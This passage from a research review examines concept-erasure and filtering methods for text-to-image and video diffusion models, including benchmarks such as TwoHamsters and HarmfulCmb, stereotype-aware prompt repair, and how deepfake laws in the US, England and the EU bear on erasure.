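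Of 13 methods tested on single objects, none combined strong erasure with strong preservation of similar objects. STEREO, which defends against attempts to bring the target back, allowed the target to return for only 3.5% of prompts that hinted at it, but scored 18.0 out of 100 for preserving similar objects. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85.1 for preservation but allowed the target to return for 24.5% of such prompts. STEREO did more damage when the overlap was greater. Its preservation score was 32.0 for "castle", with an estimated overlap of 0.27, and 1.8 for "dog", with an overlap of 0.89.

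Wang and colleagues did not test pairs, but their definitions suggest that pairs are an extreme case of overlap. They define a concept's region by all the prompts whose images show it. A picture of a child with wine always shows a child, so the pair's region lies entirely inside the region for "child". Some of the damage the theorem would then predict is intended, however, because a prompt for a child with wine is also a prompt for a child.

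### Methods that target the combination

Since at least 2024, researchers have built methods that erase a combination but spare its parts. In *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the person running a model writes a policy, such as one against images of Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's. The system uses the unedited model to generate images that break the policy, trains a copy of the model to produce more of them, and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. In the paper's example, the edited model stops drawing the advertisement but can still draw the actor in other settings. In a separate test of the system with 32 users, 65% failed to produce forbidden content within 15 attempts.

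Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, use a method called CoGFD to address two problems. First, many combinations express the same theme, so erasing "kids drink wine" may leave "boys drink beer" untouched. Second, erasing a combination tends to damage the individual concepts in it.

For the first problem, CoGFD uses GPT-4 to build a graph of related phrases. The graph records which phrases mean the same thing, which are special cases of others, and which parts make up a combination. One copy of GPT-4 writes the graph and another checks it. In one case, the first copy listed "youth drinks beverage" as a form of underage drinking, and the second changed it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without the correction, the method would also have tried to erase the concept of teenagers drinking non-alcoholic beverages, such as lemonade.

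For the second, CoGFD trains the model to change its predictions for the combination and keep them for the parts. Let $D(p)$ be the distance between the edited and original models' noise predictions for a prompt $p$, added up over the early denoising steps. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

The first term shrinks as the predictions for the combination move away from the original ones. It cannot fall below zero, so moving further eventually brings almost no benefit. The second term grows exponentially if the predictions for the parts drift. Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which gives most of the weight to protecting the parts. As with ESD, the loss does not specify what the model should draw instead.

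The early denoising steps matter because they settle the overall structure of an image, including which things appear in it. When CoGFD trained on the first quarter of the denoising process, the CLIP score for the erased combinations fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for their parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter, which mostly adds detail, left the score for the combinations at 31.0. The graph also helps preserve the parts. When Nie and colleagues removed its links between combinations and their parts, the score for the parts dropped to 25.0.

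### How well the parts survive

The clearest figures on how erasing a combination affects its parts come from UnlearnCanvas, which tested 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style. For each pair, the researchers trained each method until a classifier recognized neither the object nor the style in images generated for that pair. They then requested images that shared only the object or only the style with the erased pair, such as a cat in another style. The table shows the percentage of these images in which the classifier recognized the shared object or style.

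| Method | Shared object | Shared style |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| Ablating Concepts | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

CoGFD was the only method that preserved both objects and styles well. SalUn, which edits only the weights most relevant to the target, kept the objects but lost more than half of the styles. Forget-Me-Not preserved styles better than objects. Most of these methods seem to break up a combination by damaging one or both of its parts. This makes sense for ESD, because it pushes the model away from the whole phrase, including the cat.

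The test is harsher than the task requires, though. A model that produces a photograph of a cat when asked for a sketch of one has already stopped producing the combination. The researchers trained until both halves were gone, which may have made the damage from other methods look larger than it would be in practice. The pairs are also all harmless, and a style that covers a whole picture differs from an object that appears beside another.

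Nie and colleagues tested harmful combinations with their own dataset, HarmfulCmb, which has ten themes of 100 combinations each. ChatGPT wrote the combinations, and the researchers checked them by looking at the images. For each theme, they trained CoGFD and five other methods on one combination and generated five images for each of the other 99. On all ten themes, human raters found fewer inappropriate images from CoGFD than from any other method.

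Part of this advantage may come from the list of related phrases that CoGFD generated from the single training example with GPT-4's help. The other methods had no such step, so the comparison doesn't show how UCE, which accepts many targets at once, would perform with the same list.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, TRuST, and reports better results for it than for CoGFD. At every training step, TRuST identifies the cross-attention weights that most affect the match between the image and the erased phrase, and trains only those weights. It uses ordinary captioned photographs to protect everything else. TRuST needed 60 training steps, compared with 150 for CoGFD.

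TRuST erased up to four combinations together: a boy holding a gun, a drunk person driving, a child drinking alcohol and a pregnant woman drinking alcohol. With all four erased, the CLIP score for the target prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1, and the score for other prompts was 30.7. Four combinations are few, and the CLIP score is a weak measure here because TRuST also uses it to choose which weights to train. A low score also doesn't show whether the gun is gone, the boy is gone or the picture no longer makes sense.

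### Whose norms the themes reflect

Five of HarmfulCmb's ten themes concern minors who drink, smoke, drive, work or handle weapons. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, pregnant women smoking, Muslims with pork and Muslims drinking alcohol. Nie and colleagues say they selected topics that may raise ethical or legal concerns, but don't say whose ethics or which country's laws they mean. They also list as a limitation that the dataset covers only content about minors, although themes such as drunk driving and Muslims with pork are not specifically about minors.

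The themes about Muslims are the most questionable. An adult Muslim who drinks wine may be breaking a religious rule, but many people, including some Muslims, would consider that a private matter. A model that draws a Christian with a glass of wine but not a Muslim with one imposes the rule on people who may not follow it. People do use pork to taunt Muslims, which is a reason to block some images, but one of the test prompts asks for an elderly Muslim tasting pork for the first time, which doesn't describe a taunt.

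Even underage drinking has unclear boundaries. One test prompt for it asks for a young person drinking from a wine glass, and that person could be 25. The legal age also differs between countries, so a picture of a 19-year-old with a beer shows an offense in some but not in others.

People disagree about how harmful such images are. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt. One of the prompts was "muslim drinking". The raters' agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The researchers had chosen images because earlier raters disagreed about them, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher.

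The differences between groups were real but modest. A randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding figure for Black and White raters was 0.57. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, so a dataset's creators can't settle it just by adding one reviewer from each group.

One response is to let whoever runs a model choose which combinations to restrict. Wang and colleagues, who built Moderator, compared the rules of social media platforms and the laws of several countries and found that they differ widely. For example, YouTube was the only platform in their comparison that explicitly banned weapon-related content. Moderator's policies therefore state a reason for each restriction. This makes the choice visible, but the choice still affects people who disagree with it.

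### TwoHamsters and its two defense rates

Zhang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, TwoHamsters, named after animals that live peacefully alone but fight to the death when put together. It contains 51 pairs and about 20,000 prompts, of which 5,851 ask for a harmful pair and 11,702 for only one part of a pair.

The researchers found the pairs by having a language model play people of different occupations, faiths, races, ages and genders and suggest combinations. They then selected 51, including 14 under hate and discrimination and 12 under violence. The selection raises the same question about norms. "Indian & Beef" treats a nationality as a religion, and it is hard to see what is unsafe about "Meteor & Earth" or "Garbage & City". The benchmark counts drawing a pair as a failure even if the pair is harmless.

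The benchmark measures safety in two ways. For each of $N$ prompts for a harmful pair, let $A=1$ if the image shows both things and $U=1$ if a judge considers it unsafe. Then

$$\text{defense rate}=1-\frac{\sum UA}{N},\qquad \text{conditional defense rate}=1-\frac{\sum UA}{\sum A}.$$

The first is the share of prompts that don't produce a harmful pair, for whatever reason. The second is the share of safe images among only those in which both things appear.

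Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a defense rate of 58.54% but a conditional rate of 14.67%. It drew both things for 48.59% of the prompts. Out of every 100 prompts, about 51.4 gave images that lacked at least one of the two things, 7.1 gave safe images with both, and 41.5 gave harmful ones. Nearly nine tenths of the 58.54% defense rate therefore came from the model's failure to draw what the prompt asked for.

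| Model | Defense rate (%) | Conditional defense rate (%) | Both things drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 58.54 | 14.67 | 48.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.81 | 9.88 | 61.24 |
| SDXL | 28.45 | 6.81 | 76.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 9.45 | 3.09 | 93.43 |
| FLUX.1 | 1.57 | 0.93 | 99.35 |

As models get better at following prompts, this accidental protection disappears. Erasure researchers who keep testing on version 1.4 are therefore likely to underestimate compositional harm in current models.

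FLUX.1's figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the prompts. They used FLUX.1 to generate a test image for each candidate prompt and discarded prompts whose images lacked the right things or didn't look unsafe as intended. A model will naturally score badly on prompts selected for its failures. The researchers didn't use the other models to select prompts, but those models show the same trend.

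The conditional rates also depend on an automatic judge, which combines CLIP's image encoder with three small classifiers trained on TwoHamsters, one for each of the two things and one for safety. Its scores correlated well with the consensus of three human raters on 500 images from that benchmark ($r=0.83$), but the correlation fell to 0.49 on 500 images from HarmfulCmb, whose combinations were not in its training data. The judge may have learned to label an image unsafe whenever it contains both halves of a familiar pair. That would push the conditional rate toward zero even if the images were harmless, such as a picture of a child standing near someone else's wine bottle.

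### Erasing pairs from SDXL

Zhang and colleagues also tested nine ways of suppressing a pair in SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The table shows five of the nine. KSCU, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, concentrates on the most important denoising steps. A negative prompt steers each image away from a given text. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Defense rate | Conditional defense rate | Single parts drawn | Safe combinations drawn | Other harmful pairs drawn |
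|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unedited | 22.75 | 6.22 | 95.93 | 89.80 | 88.52 |
| Negative prompt | 34.12 | 9.82 | 94.47 | 83.60 | 71.75 |
| UCE | 38.60 | 10.76 | 93.07 | 89.06 | 70.17 |
| ESD | 39.87 | 14.89 | 93.31 | 88.60 | 71.85 |
| CoGFD | 37.57 | 11.78 | 95.44 | 89.62 | 74.48 |
| KSCU | 44.62 | 13.13 | 91.32 | 88.24 | 71.41 |

KSCU raised the defense rate most, from 22.75% to 44.62%, but raised the conditional rate only from 6.22% to 13.13%. ESD had the best conditional rate, at 14.89%. Even after the most successful erasures, when both things appeared in an image, the judge still rated it unsafe about six times out of seven. Much of the improvement in the defense rate came from drawing the complete pair less often. This is a legitimate way to prevent the harm, since an image without the wine doesn't show underage drinking, but even with KSCU more than half of the requests still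 produced unsafe images.

CoGFD, a method designed for combinations, prevented fewer harmful images than ESD, UCE or KSCU. It preserved the individual concepts almost perfectly, as it did in its developers' tests. The heavy weight it gives to protecting those concepts may explain both results.

The last column, which the paper treats as a measure of lost usefulness, should be read differently. Its prompts describe harmful pairs that the researchers had not erased. With all five methods, the model drew these pairs less often, but with four of them it drew safe combinations nearly as often as before. General damage to the model's ability to combine concepts, of the kind that often follows nudity removal, should have affected both. The erasures may have spread to other harmful pairs, which would be welcome, or these prompts may be harder and so more sensitive to any change in the model.

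This experiment is too limited to rule out erasure as a defense against compositional harm. It covers ten pairs, and its results depend on the automatic judge. Zhang and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, which most of the methods' developers had tuned for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Settings chosen for SDXL might improve the results considerably. The experiment also leaves out TRuST.

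### Catching the combination afterward

If a combination is hard to remove from the model, a filter could look for it in the finished image instead, but existing filters often miss it. On harmful images from FLUX.1, the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion caught none, and Q16 caught 53%. A text classifier that reads only the prompt caught 83%, but it also flagged roughly 35% of the safe cases (calculated from its published accuracy and precision). It may not do as well on real users' prompts. The language model that wrote the test prompts had instructions to convey the harm, so their wording may reveal it more clearly than a user's would.

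Zhang and colleagues retrained two image classifiers on half of TwoHamsters. When the test used new prompts for the same pairs, the share of harmful images caught rose from 21% to 91% for one classifier and from 25% to 85% for the other. When the test used pairs missing from the training data, the classifiers caught 68% and 70%. They had learned something that applies to new combinations, but they still missed almost a third of the harmful images in that test.

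A model that reasons about the image might do better with harmful pairs that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety report on its image generator, describes such a monitor. It checks the input text, any input images and the finished picture against written policies. In principle, it could recognize that a bleach bottle, though harmless on a shelf, is dangerous in a puppy's bath.

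Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-image-2 through its programming interface, which may not have the same safeguards as ChatGPT. The conditional defense rate was 4.2% for text prompts, 22.8% when the request asked the model to merge two safe pictures, and 26.9% when it asked the model to add one of the two things to a picture of the other. These rates again come from the judge trained on TwoHamsters. OpenAI's policies may also permit some of the pairs. Most companies' published policies would not forbid a picture of garbage in a city, for example.

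## Relations, actions and stereotypes

Relational harm depends on who does what to whom. A picture of a woman walking a dog on a collar and leash is ordinary. If the dog holds the leash and the woman wears the collar, the picture degrades her, even though it contains the same things.

Relational harm therefore needs its own definition. The TwoHamsters benchmark defines compositional harm by the set of things in an image. Both pictures here contain the set {woman, dog, collar, leash}, so a rule based only on the set must allow both or block both. In practice, compositional and relational harm overlap. For example, a picture of a child with a glass of wine shows underage drinking only if the child is the one drinking.

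### How word lists lose the roles

Adding the verb to the list doesn't help, because "woman", "dog" and "leads" all appear in both "a woman leads a dog" and "a dog leads a woman". An erasure method can tell the two requests apart only if the text encoder does. Suppose an encoder simply added up one vector $w$ for each word. The embeddings $e$ would then be identical:

$$e(\text{woman leads dog}) = w_{\text{woman}} + w_{\text{leads}} + w_{\text{dog}} = e(\text{dog leads woman})$$

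If two requests gave the image model identical inputs, no edit to the model could remove one picture and keep the other. Erasing "a child with wine" is easier in this respect, because that request has a different embedding from a request for a child alone.

CLIP's text encoder does better than this, because its vector for "dog" also depends on the words before it. But its embedding of a combination is often close to the sum of the embeddings of its parts, so the difference between the two word orders may be small. As with the child and the wine, an edit that relies on a small difference can easily affect other prompts.

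CLIP's training also does little to make it represent roles well. CLIP can usually match a photograph of a woman walking a dog to its caption from the words "woman" and "dog" alone. Word order matters only when the same training step includes a caption with the same words in other roles, which must be rare. This conclusion is inferred from the training task, not from a measurement of how well CLIP distinguishes roles.

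Newer models often use other encoders. Flux takes its detailed text information from T5, a language model, and uses CLIP only for a coarse summary of the prompt. In *EraseAnything*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the words of a prompt, found that Flux still drew its main features, and concluded that the model is not sensitive to word order. This seems to suggest that using T5 does not make Flux better at handling roles, even though the paper describes T5 as suited to whole sentences and CLIP as suited to individual words.

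That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from a single prompt. The prompt listed the features of one naked person, so it contained no roles to mix up. Shuffled versions of the prompt also produced both explicit and ordinary images, which suggests that word order did affect the feature targeted for erasure.

### Erasing a kiss

EraseAnything erases concepts from Flux by training a LoRA adapter with ESD's formula, applied to the velocity that Flux predicts instead of to noise. It also penalizes the model's attention to the target word. The adapter overfitted to the word's position when the word was always in the same place, so Gao and colleagues shuffle the prompt's words during training.

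Shuffling makes sense for a single word such as "kiss", but not for a relation with distinct roles, because half of all random orderings of "a dog leads a woman" put "woman" before "dog". Training would then push the model away from the ordinary picture of a woman leading a dog about as often as from the degrading one. Even without shuffling, the attention penalty would have to fall on "woman", "leads" or "dog", which harmless prompts also depend on.

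*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and adds a limit on how much each training step may harm other concepts. It compares nine methods on ten entities such as "soccer", ten abstractions such as artistic styles, and ten relationships such as "kiss". Each cell below gives the score for the erased concept (lower is better), then the score for other concepts (higher is better). Lower is also better in the last column.

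| Method on Flux | Entities | Abstractions | Relationships | Synonyms of relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 14.8 / 24.2 | 25.8 / 23.1 | 22.7 / 23.6 | 23.1 |
| ESD-u | 12.8 / 24.7 | 22.8 / 21.3 | 20.5 / 22.2 | 22.0 |
| UCE | 12.4 / 19.6 | 20.4 / 18.0 | 18.9 / 17.6 | 23.8 |
| MACE | 13.8 / 25.2 | 22.6 / 24.6 | 20.1 / 22.5 | 20.2 |
| EraseAnything | 12.5 / 26.7 | 20.8 / 25.7 | 18.4 / 25.2 | 19.3 |
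| EraseAnything++ | 12.4 / 26.9 | 20.6 / 25.7 | 18.5 / 25.6 | 19.1 |

It is unclear what these numbers measure. Both papers call them classification accuracies, which would mean that 18.4% of images still showed the relationship after erasure with EraseAnything. But while both papers report 18.4 for the relationships erased with this method, Gao and colleagues report 90.2 for the concepts that should survive, and Fan and colleagues report 25.2. The lower figures are probably CLIP scores, which rarely rise much above 30.

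In the table, relationships appear harder to erase selectively than entities. With EraseAnything++, other concepts score 7.1 points higher than the erased one for relationships and 14.5 points higher for entities. For MACE, the gaps are 2.4 and 11.4. But the comparison leaves out the unedited Flux model, so the higher scores for erased relationships may only reflect how CLIP scores words like "kiss". The older methods, ESD, UCE and MACE, were also at a disadvantage. Flux has no separate cross-attention layers, so Gao and colleagues had to apply these methods to different parts of the model than usual.

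A larger problem is that "kiss" hardly tests roles. It has a name and a typical look, two faces close together. The picture is usually much the same whichever person the prompt mentions first. Erasing "kiss" is therefore more like erasing an object than erasing "a dog leads a woman" while keeping "a woman leads a dog".

A direct test would use pairs of prompts with the roles swapped. Let $h$ be the harmful arrangement and $s$ the harmless one, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of images that show the requested arrangement before and after erasure. The selectivity of the edit is then

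$$S = \big[p_0(h)-p_1(h)\big] - \big[p_0(s)-p_1(s)\big]$$

If the original model draws both arrangements reliably, a perfect edit scores close to 1, and an edit that removes both scores 0. The test would need a newer model than Stable Diffusion 1.4, and someone would first have to check that the model assigns the roles correctly.

### Relationships among the abstractions

*Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests erasure on Z-Image Turbo, a model that processes text and image tokens with the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning made this model produce noise, so Z-Erase applies its changes only to the text tokens. It too shuffles the words of its training prompts.

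Jiang and colleagues have a separate group for artistic styles but not for relationships. They count "Shake Hand", "Kiss" and "Hug" as abstractions, along with "Time", "Explosion", "Green", "Origami", "Fried", "Amidst" and "Sad". The published scores are averages over all ten abstractions, so they don't show how well any method erased the three relationships. The prompts follow the pattern "A close scene of Kiss" and mention no participants, so there are no roles to swap.

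The experiment includes the unedited model, so the change in scores under each method can be calculated. The next table shows how far scores fell for the erased abstractions and for the concepts that should have survived.

| Method on Z-Image Turbo | Fall for erased abstractions | Fall for other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| ESD-u | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| UCE | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| MACE | 5.4 | 0.7 |
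| EraseAnything | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Z-Erase | 6.2 | 0.2 |

Ablating Concepts, ESD-u and UCE damaged other concepts almost as much as the targets, so most of their apparent erasure was a general loss of quality. MACE, EraseAnything and Z-Erase were much more selective. This ranking doesn't hold for everyday objects, where Z-Erase lowered the score by only 1.6 points for erased concepts and by 3.2 for the others.

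These scores also support reading the figures as CLIP scores rather than accuracy percentages. The unedited model scores only 24.7 on the entities to be erased, which include cars, cats and pizza. If that were a percentage, the model would draw them recognizably only about a quarter of the time, which is surely too low for a current image model.

### Actions in video

Video is more natural for testing actions, because a single frame may not show whether someone is stroking a dog or hitting it. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the toxicity of videos that Open-Sora, an openly available video model, generated from the prompts of a safety benchmark. EraseAnything++ lowered the average score from 73.3 to 30.0 for animal abuse and from 78.1 to 35.6 for racism.

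Animal abuse depends on what a person does to an animal, so this result comes closer to relational harm than the tests with "kiss" do. But the ratings cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the edited model can still draw a vet treating a dog. A video with no dog in it would also get a low score.

Erasure can also suppress actions in general. VideoEraser, an earlier method, removed much of the nudity from Open-Sora's videos, but it often left them almost still, without the action in the prompt. On a general benchmark, the share of videos with real motion fell from 57.6% to 19.4% with VideoEraser, compared with 55.8% for EraseAnything++. A method that suppresses motion will prevent harmless actions as well as some violent ones.

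### Stereotypes as subject, predicate and object

Stereotypes pose a related problem. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) argues that hateful images usually come from prompts that link an ordinary word for a group of people to an ordinary object or action, and rarely from a single hateful word. A prompt might describe the group with weapons, as criminals or in a position of submission. An erasure method that looks for one harmful direction has nothing to act on until the group is combined with the object or action.

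TIDIER stores this knowledge in a graph with 49 concepts, such as "Muslims" and "Gay Men", each with a neutral term chosen by people. The graph links these concepts to slurs, coded terms and 31 subject-predicate-object patterns. The researchers wrote seven patterns from stereotypes documented in hate speech research. They extracted the other 24 automatically from collections of hateful text by parsing each sentence and keeping the predicate-object combinations that often occurred with a particular group.

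Unlike a list, a triple can show who acts on whom, since (dog, leads, woman) differs from (woman, leads, dog). TIDIER also takes the relation from the prompt's text, so it doesn't depend on how well the image model's encoder represents roles.

It first prepares a repaired version of the prompt:

1. It replaces slurs and coded terms with the neutral term for the group.
2. It looks for the stored patterns and rewrites the whole phrase when it finds one. For example, "a Muslim near explosives" becomes "a Muslim person walking through an airport".
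3. If neither step applies, it compares the prompt's embedding with those of the stored concepts and uses the neutral term for a close match.

Sampling nevertheless starts from the original prompt, so that TIDIER can check what the model actually draws. At step 46 of 50, it decodes a preview of the image and computes the preview's embedding $v_t$. It then compares this with the embeddings of harmful concepts, $\mu_c$, and safe contexts, $\nu_s$:

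$$m(t) = \max_c\,\langle v_t,\mu_c\rangle - \max_s\,\langle v_t,\nu_s\rangle$$

In practice, the harmful part of this score also uses evidence from the prompt and the graph. If the result exceeds a threshold, TIDIER goes back to step 18 and continues with the repaired prompt. It can also blend in part of a neutral reference image and repeat the process. The check comes late because harmful and harmless images are hard to tell apart earlier. It adds about 2% to generation time when the image passes and up to 74% when the image needs repair.

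### How TIDIER compares with erasure

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts, of which 400 were openly hateful or otherwise harmful, 400 implied harm and 200 were harmless. LlavaGuard, which shares no components with TIDIER, scored the toxicity of the images. RECE and TRCE are erasure methods that edit the weights.

| Method | Toxicity, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Toxicity, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
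| Unedited | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| SAFREE | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| RECE | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| TRCE | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| TIDIER, prompt repair only | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| TIDIER, full method | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The full method did best on both models, though it beat TRCE by only 0.03 and 0.04. Three other scorers ranked the methods in much the same order. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt repair alone did worse than both erasure methods. The scores combine results for openly harmful prompts and prompts with implied harm, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling relations.

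The tests on prompts alone are more informative. With only the list of slurs and coded terms, TIDIER's F1 score for detecting implied harm was 0.41. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the method flags). Adding the patterns raised the score to 0.79, and adding the embedding comparison raised it to 0.81. The score for detecting open harm stayed at 0.91 throughout, so the patterns helped only with implied harm, as the researchers expected.

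Repair worked best when it covered the whole relation. In a test on 430 prompts that matched a pattern, replacing only the subject left 76% of the harmful structures intact, replacing only the object left 41%, and rewriting the whole phrase left 8%.

When a small language model, Gemma 4 E2B, rewrote the same prompts, it left only 6% intact. But it also altered 82% of the harmless prompts about identity, often by removing any mention of the group, whereas TIDIER with slur lists and patterns altered 11%. A larger language model might rewrite more selectively, which would weaken the case for building a graph.

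The tests of rewinding are weaker evidence. On harmful prompts, rewinding to step 18 reduced the average harm score from 0.86 to 0.62, and repeated repair reduced it to 0.24. The score comes from TIDIER's own graph, so these reductions mainly show that the images moved away from content labeled harmful in that graph.

### Objections to the approach

TIDIER can recognize only the stereotypes that its patterns cover. It has 31 patterns for 49 concepts, so if each pattern concerns a single group, at least 18 concepts have none. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps by removing slurs, coded terms and patterns from the graph. When they removed a quarter of these, toxicity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.15, slightly worse than with RECE and TRCE. When they removed half, toxicity rose to 0.21 and F1 for implied harm fell from 0.81 to 0.58.

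A separate component looks for harmful concepts that the graph lacks and proposes additions for people to review. It responded to 79% of prompts whose concept the researchers had deliberately removed, and to only 3% of harmless ones. When half of the graph was removed, it raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.67, which recovered less than half of the loss.

The patterns also depend on judgments about what is hateful and what should replace it. Six annotators with relevant backgrounds approved more than 85% of the graph content they rated. But the sources are mostly in English, and the researchers acknowledge that the judgments may not suit other cultures. Even the airport example is debatable, because it removes the explosives but puts a Muslim person in another setting that people associate with terrorism.

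Like Safe Latent Diffusion, TIDIER leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is no substitute for erasure when people can download the model. If a company controls its own servers, however, its staff can see which entry in the graph caused a change and correct it without retraining. The researchers recommend telling users when the system has altered their request.

The results may also have limited bearing on relations in the strict sense. "A Muslim near explosives" and "explosives near a Muslim" describe the same scene, so the harm lies in the combination, whichever is the subject. Images of one group dominating another do depend on roles, but the main experiments don't compare prompts with the roles swapped. The check during sampling doesn't preserve the roles either, because it compares the whole image with an average embedding for each concept. If the prompt mentions only a guard and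 a prisoner, and the model generates an image of one beating the other, the patterns have no relation to match.

There is therefore very little evidence on relational harm. The actions erased in the image tests look much the same with the roles reversed, the video ratings don't cover harmless actions, and TIDIER's examples mostly pair a group with an object. None of these experiments shows that a method can remove a harmful arrangement while keeping a harmless arrangement of the same parts.

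## Harm that depends on facts outside the image

Suppose an actress approves a realistic nude picture of herself for a film, and the studio generates it. Without her knowledge, a former colleague enters the same prompt into the same model, with the same starting noise, and gets an identical picture. Only the second picture wrongs her, but nobody could tell the two apart by looking.

Contextual harm depends on facts outside the image, such as consent, audience or place of publication. A gory picture of a wound is appropriate in a nursing textbook but not in an anonymous message to a child. An erasure method may therefore have no difference to detect between harmful and harmless pictures, whereas in cases of relational harm the pictures look different.

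### The argument from identical images

The example supports a short argument about the limits of erasure:

1. Erasure determines what a model draws for a given input.
2. The same image can be harmful in one context and harmless in another.
3. Erasure must therefore allow the image in both contexts or block it in both.

Let $G_{\theta'}(p,z)$ be the image that an edited model with weights $\theta'$ generates from the prompt $p$ and the random numbers $z$. The context $k$, which includes whether the actress agreed, is not an input, so the studio and the colleague get the same image if they use the same $p$ and $z$.

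The first premise holds for methods that edit the weights. Sampling-time methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion can treat users differently, but only if the operator knows something about each user, and that knowledge comes from an account or a contract, not from the erasure method. Erasure is also imperfect, so some images it is meant to block will get through, but there is no reason to expect these to be the ones with consent.

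One objection to the second premise is that the harm lies in making or sending the image, never in the image itself. Even if that is true, an edit to the model can't prevent the colleague's act without also preventing the studio's. A better objection is that some content is unacceptable in practically every context. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which no one's consent can make acceptable. The European Union bans AI systems that generate it, and the law's recitals (its explanatory introduction) leave room only for narrow purposes such as criminal investigations and authorized safety testing. A publicly available model doesn't need to serve those purposes, so its developer can block the content for everyone.

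The conclusion also depends on the two inputs being the same, but real prompts often contain clues that distinguish them. A request for a diagram of breast self-examination differs from a request for pornography and should produce a different picture. Such clues are useful because a user who fakes them gets a different picture from the one they wanted. Clues about consent are less reliable. The colleague can add "she has agreed to this" to the prompt as easily as the studio can, and a signed release form is not part of the prompt.

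Even when no clue helps, blocking both images can be the right policy. Suppose a share $q$ of the requests for some kind of image lack consent. Let $h$ be the harm from fulfilling one of these and $b$ the loss from refusing a request that has consent. Blocking everything is better when

$$q\,h > (1-q)\,b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If $h$ is 20 times $b$, to use an invented figure, blocking is better when more than one request in 21 lacks consent. Realistic nudes of named people could easily exceed that share, but anatomical drawings almost certainly would not. The argument from identical images therefore shows that erasure disadvantages people who have consent, not that erasure is a mistake. The usual tests of erasure don't measure how many such people there are.

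### What the law prohibits

Recent laws on sexual deepfakes make the same distinction as the thought experiment. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a U.S. federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. The term covers intimate images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. If the person shown is an adult, publication is an offense only if the person did not consent to it, the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, the content is not a matter of public concern, and the publication causes harm or the publisher intends it to. No one can check any of these conditions from the image alone.

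The Act also distinguishes consent to creation from consent to publication. If the actress agrees to the studio's picture but not to its release, publishing it can still be a crime. However, the Congressional Research Service report *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the Act does not define "publish", so the boundary is not entirely clear.

In England and Wales, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offense merely to create, intentionally and without consent, a "purported intimate image" of another adult. The offense has been in force since February 6, 2026, and covers only images that look like a photograph or film. A person who reasonably believes that the other adult consents commits no offense, and a court must consider what steps the person took to find out. Requesting such an image without consent is a separate offense, whether or not anyone creates it. The colleague may therefore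 still commit an offense by sending the request to an erased model, even if the model returns a picture of a landscape.

The European Union's ban applies to AI systems and took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which covers placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

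The next table compares the rules for images of adults.

| | United States | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Publishing online | Creating or requesting | Supplying or using an AI system |
| Content | Intimate image that could pass for authentic | Apparent photograph or film of someone in an intimate state | Realistic image of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity |
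| Whose image | An identifiable person's | Another person's | An identifiable person's |
| Consent that matters | To publication | To creation or to the request | To generation or manipulation |
| Other relevant facts | Public concern, earlier exposure, harm or intent | Reasonable belief in consent, reasonable excuse | The system's purpose and safeguards, the user's purpose |

All three sets of rules depend on intimate content as well as identity and consent. They don't cover nudes of invented people or ordinary clothed portraits of real people. The European Union's recitals state that the ban does not affect nudes that depict no identifiable person. They also allow medical imaging with the patient's consent and, in exceptional cases, without it when doctors are treating someone who is unable to consent.

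### Erasing nudity or erasing a face

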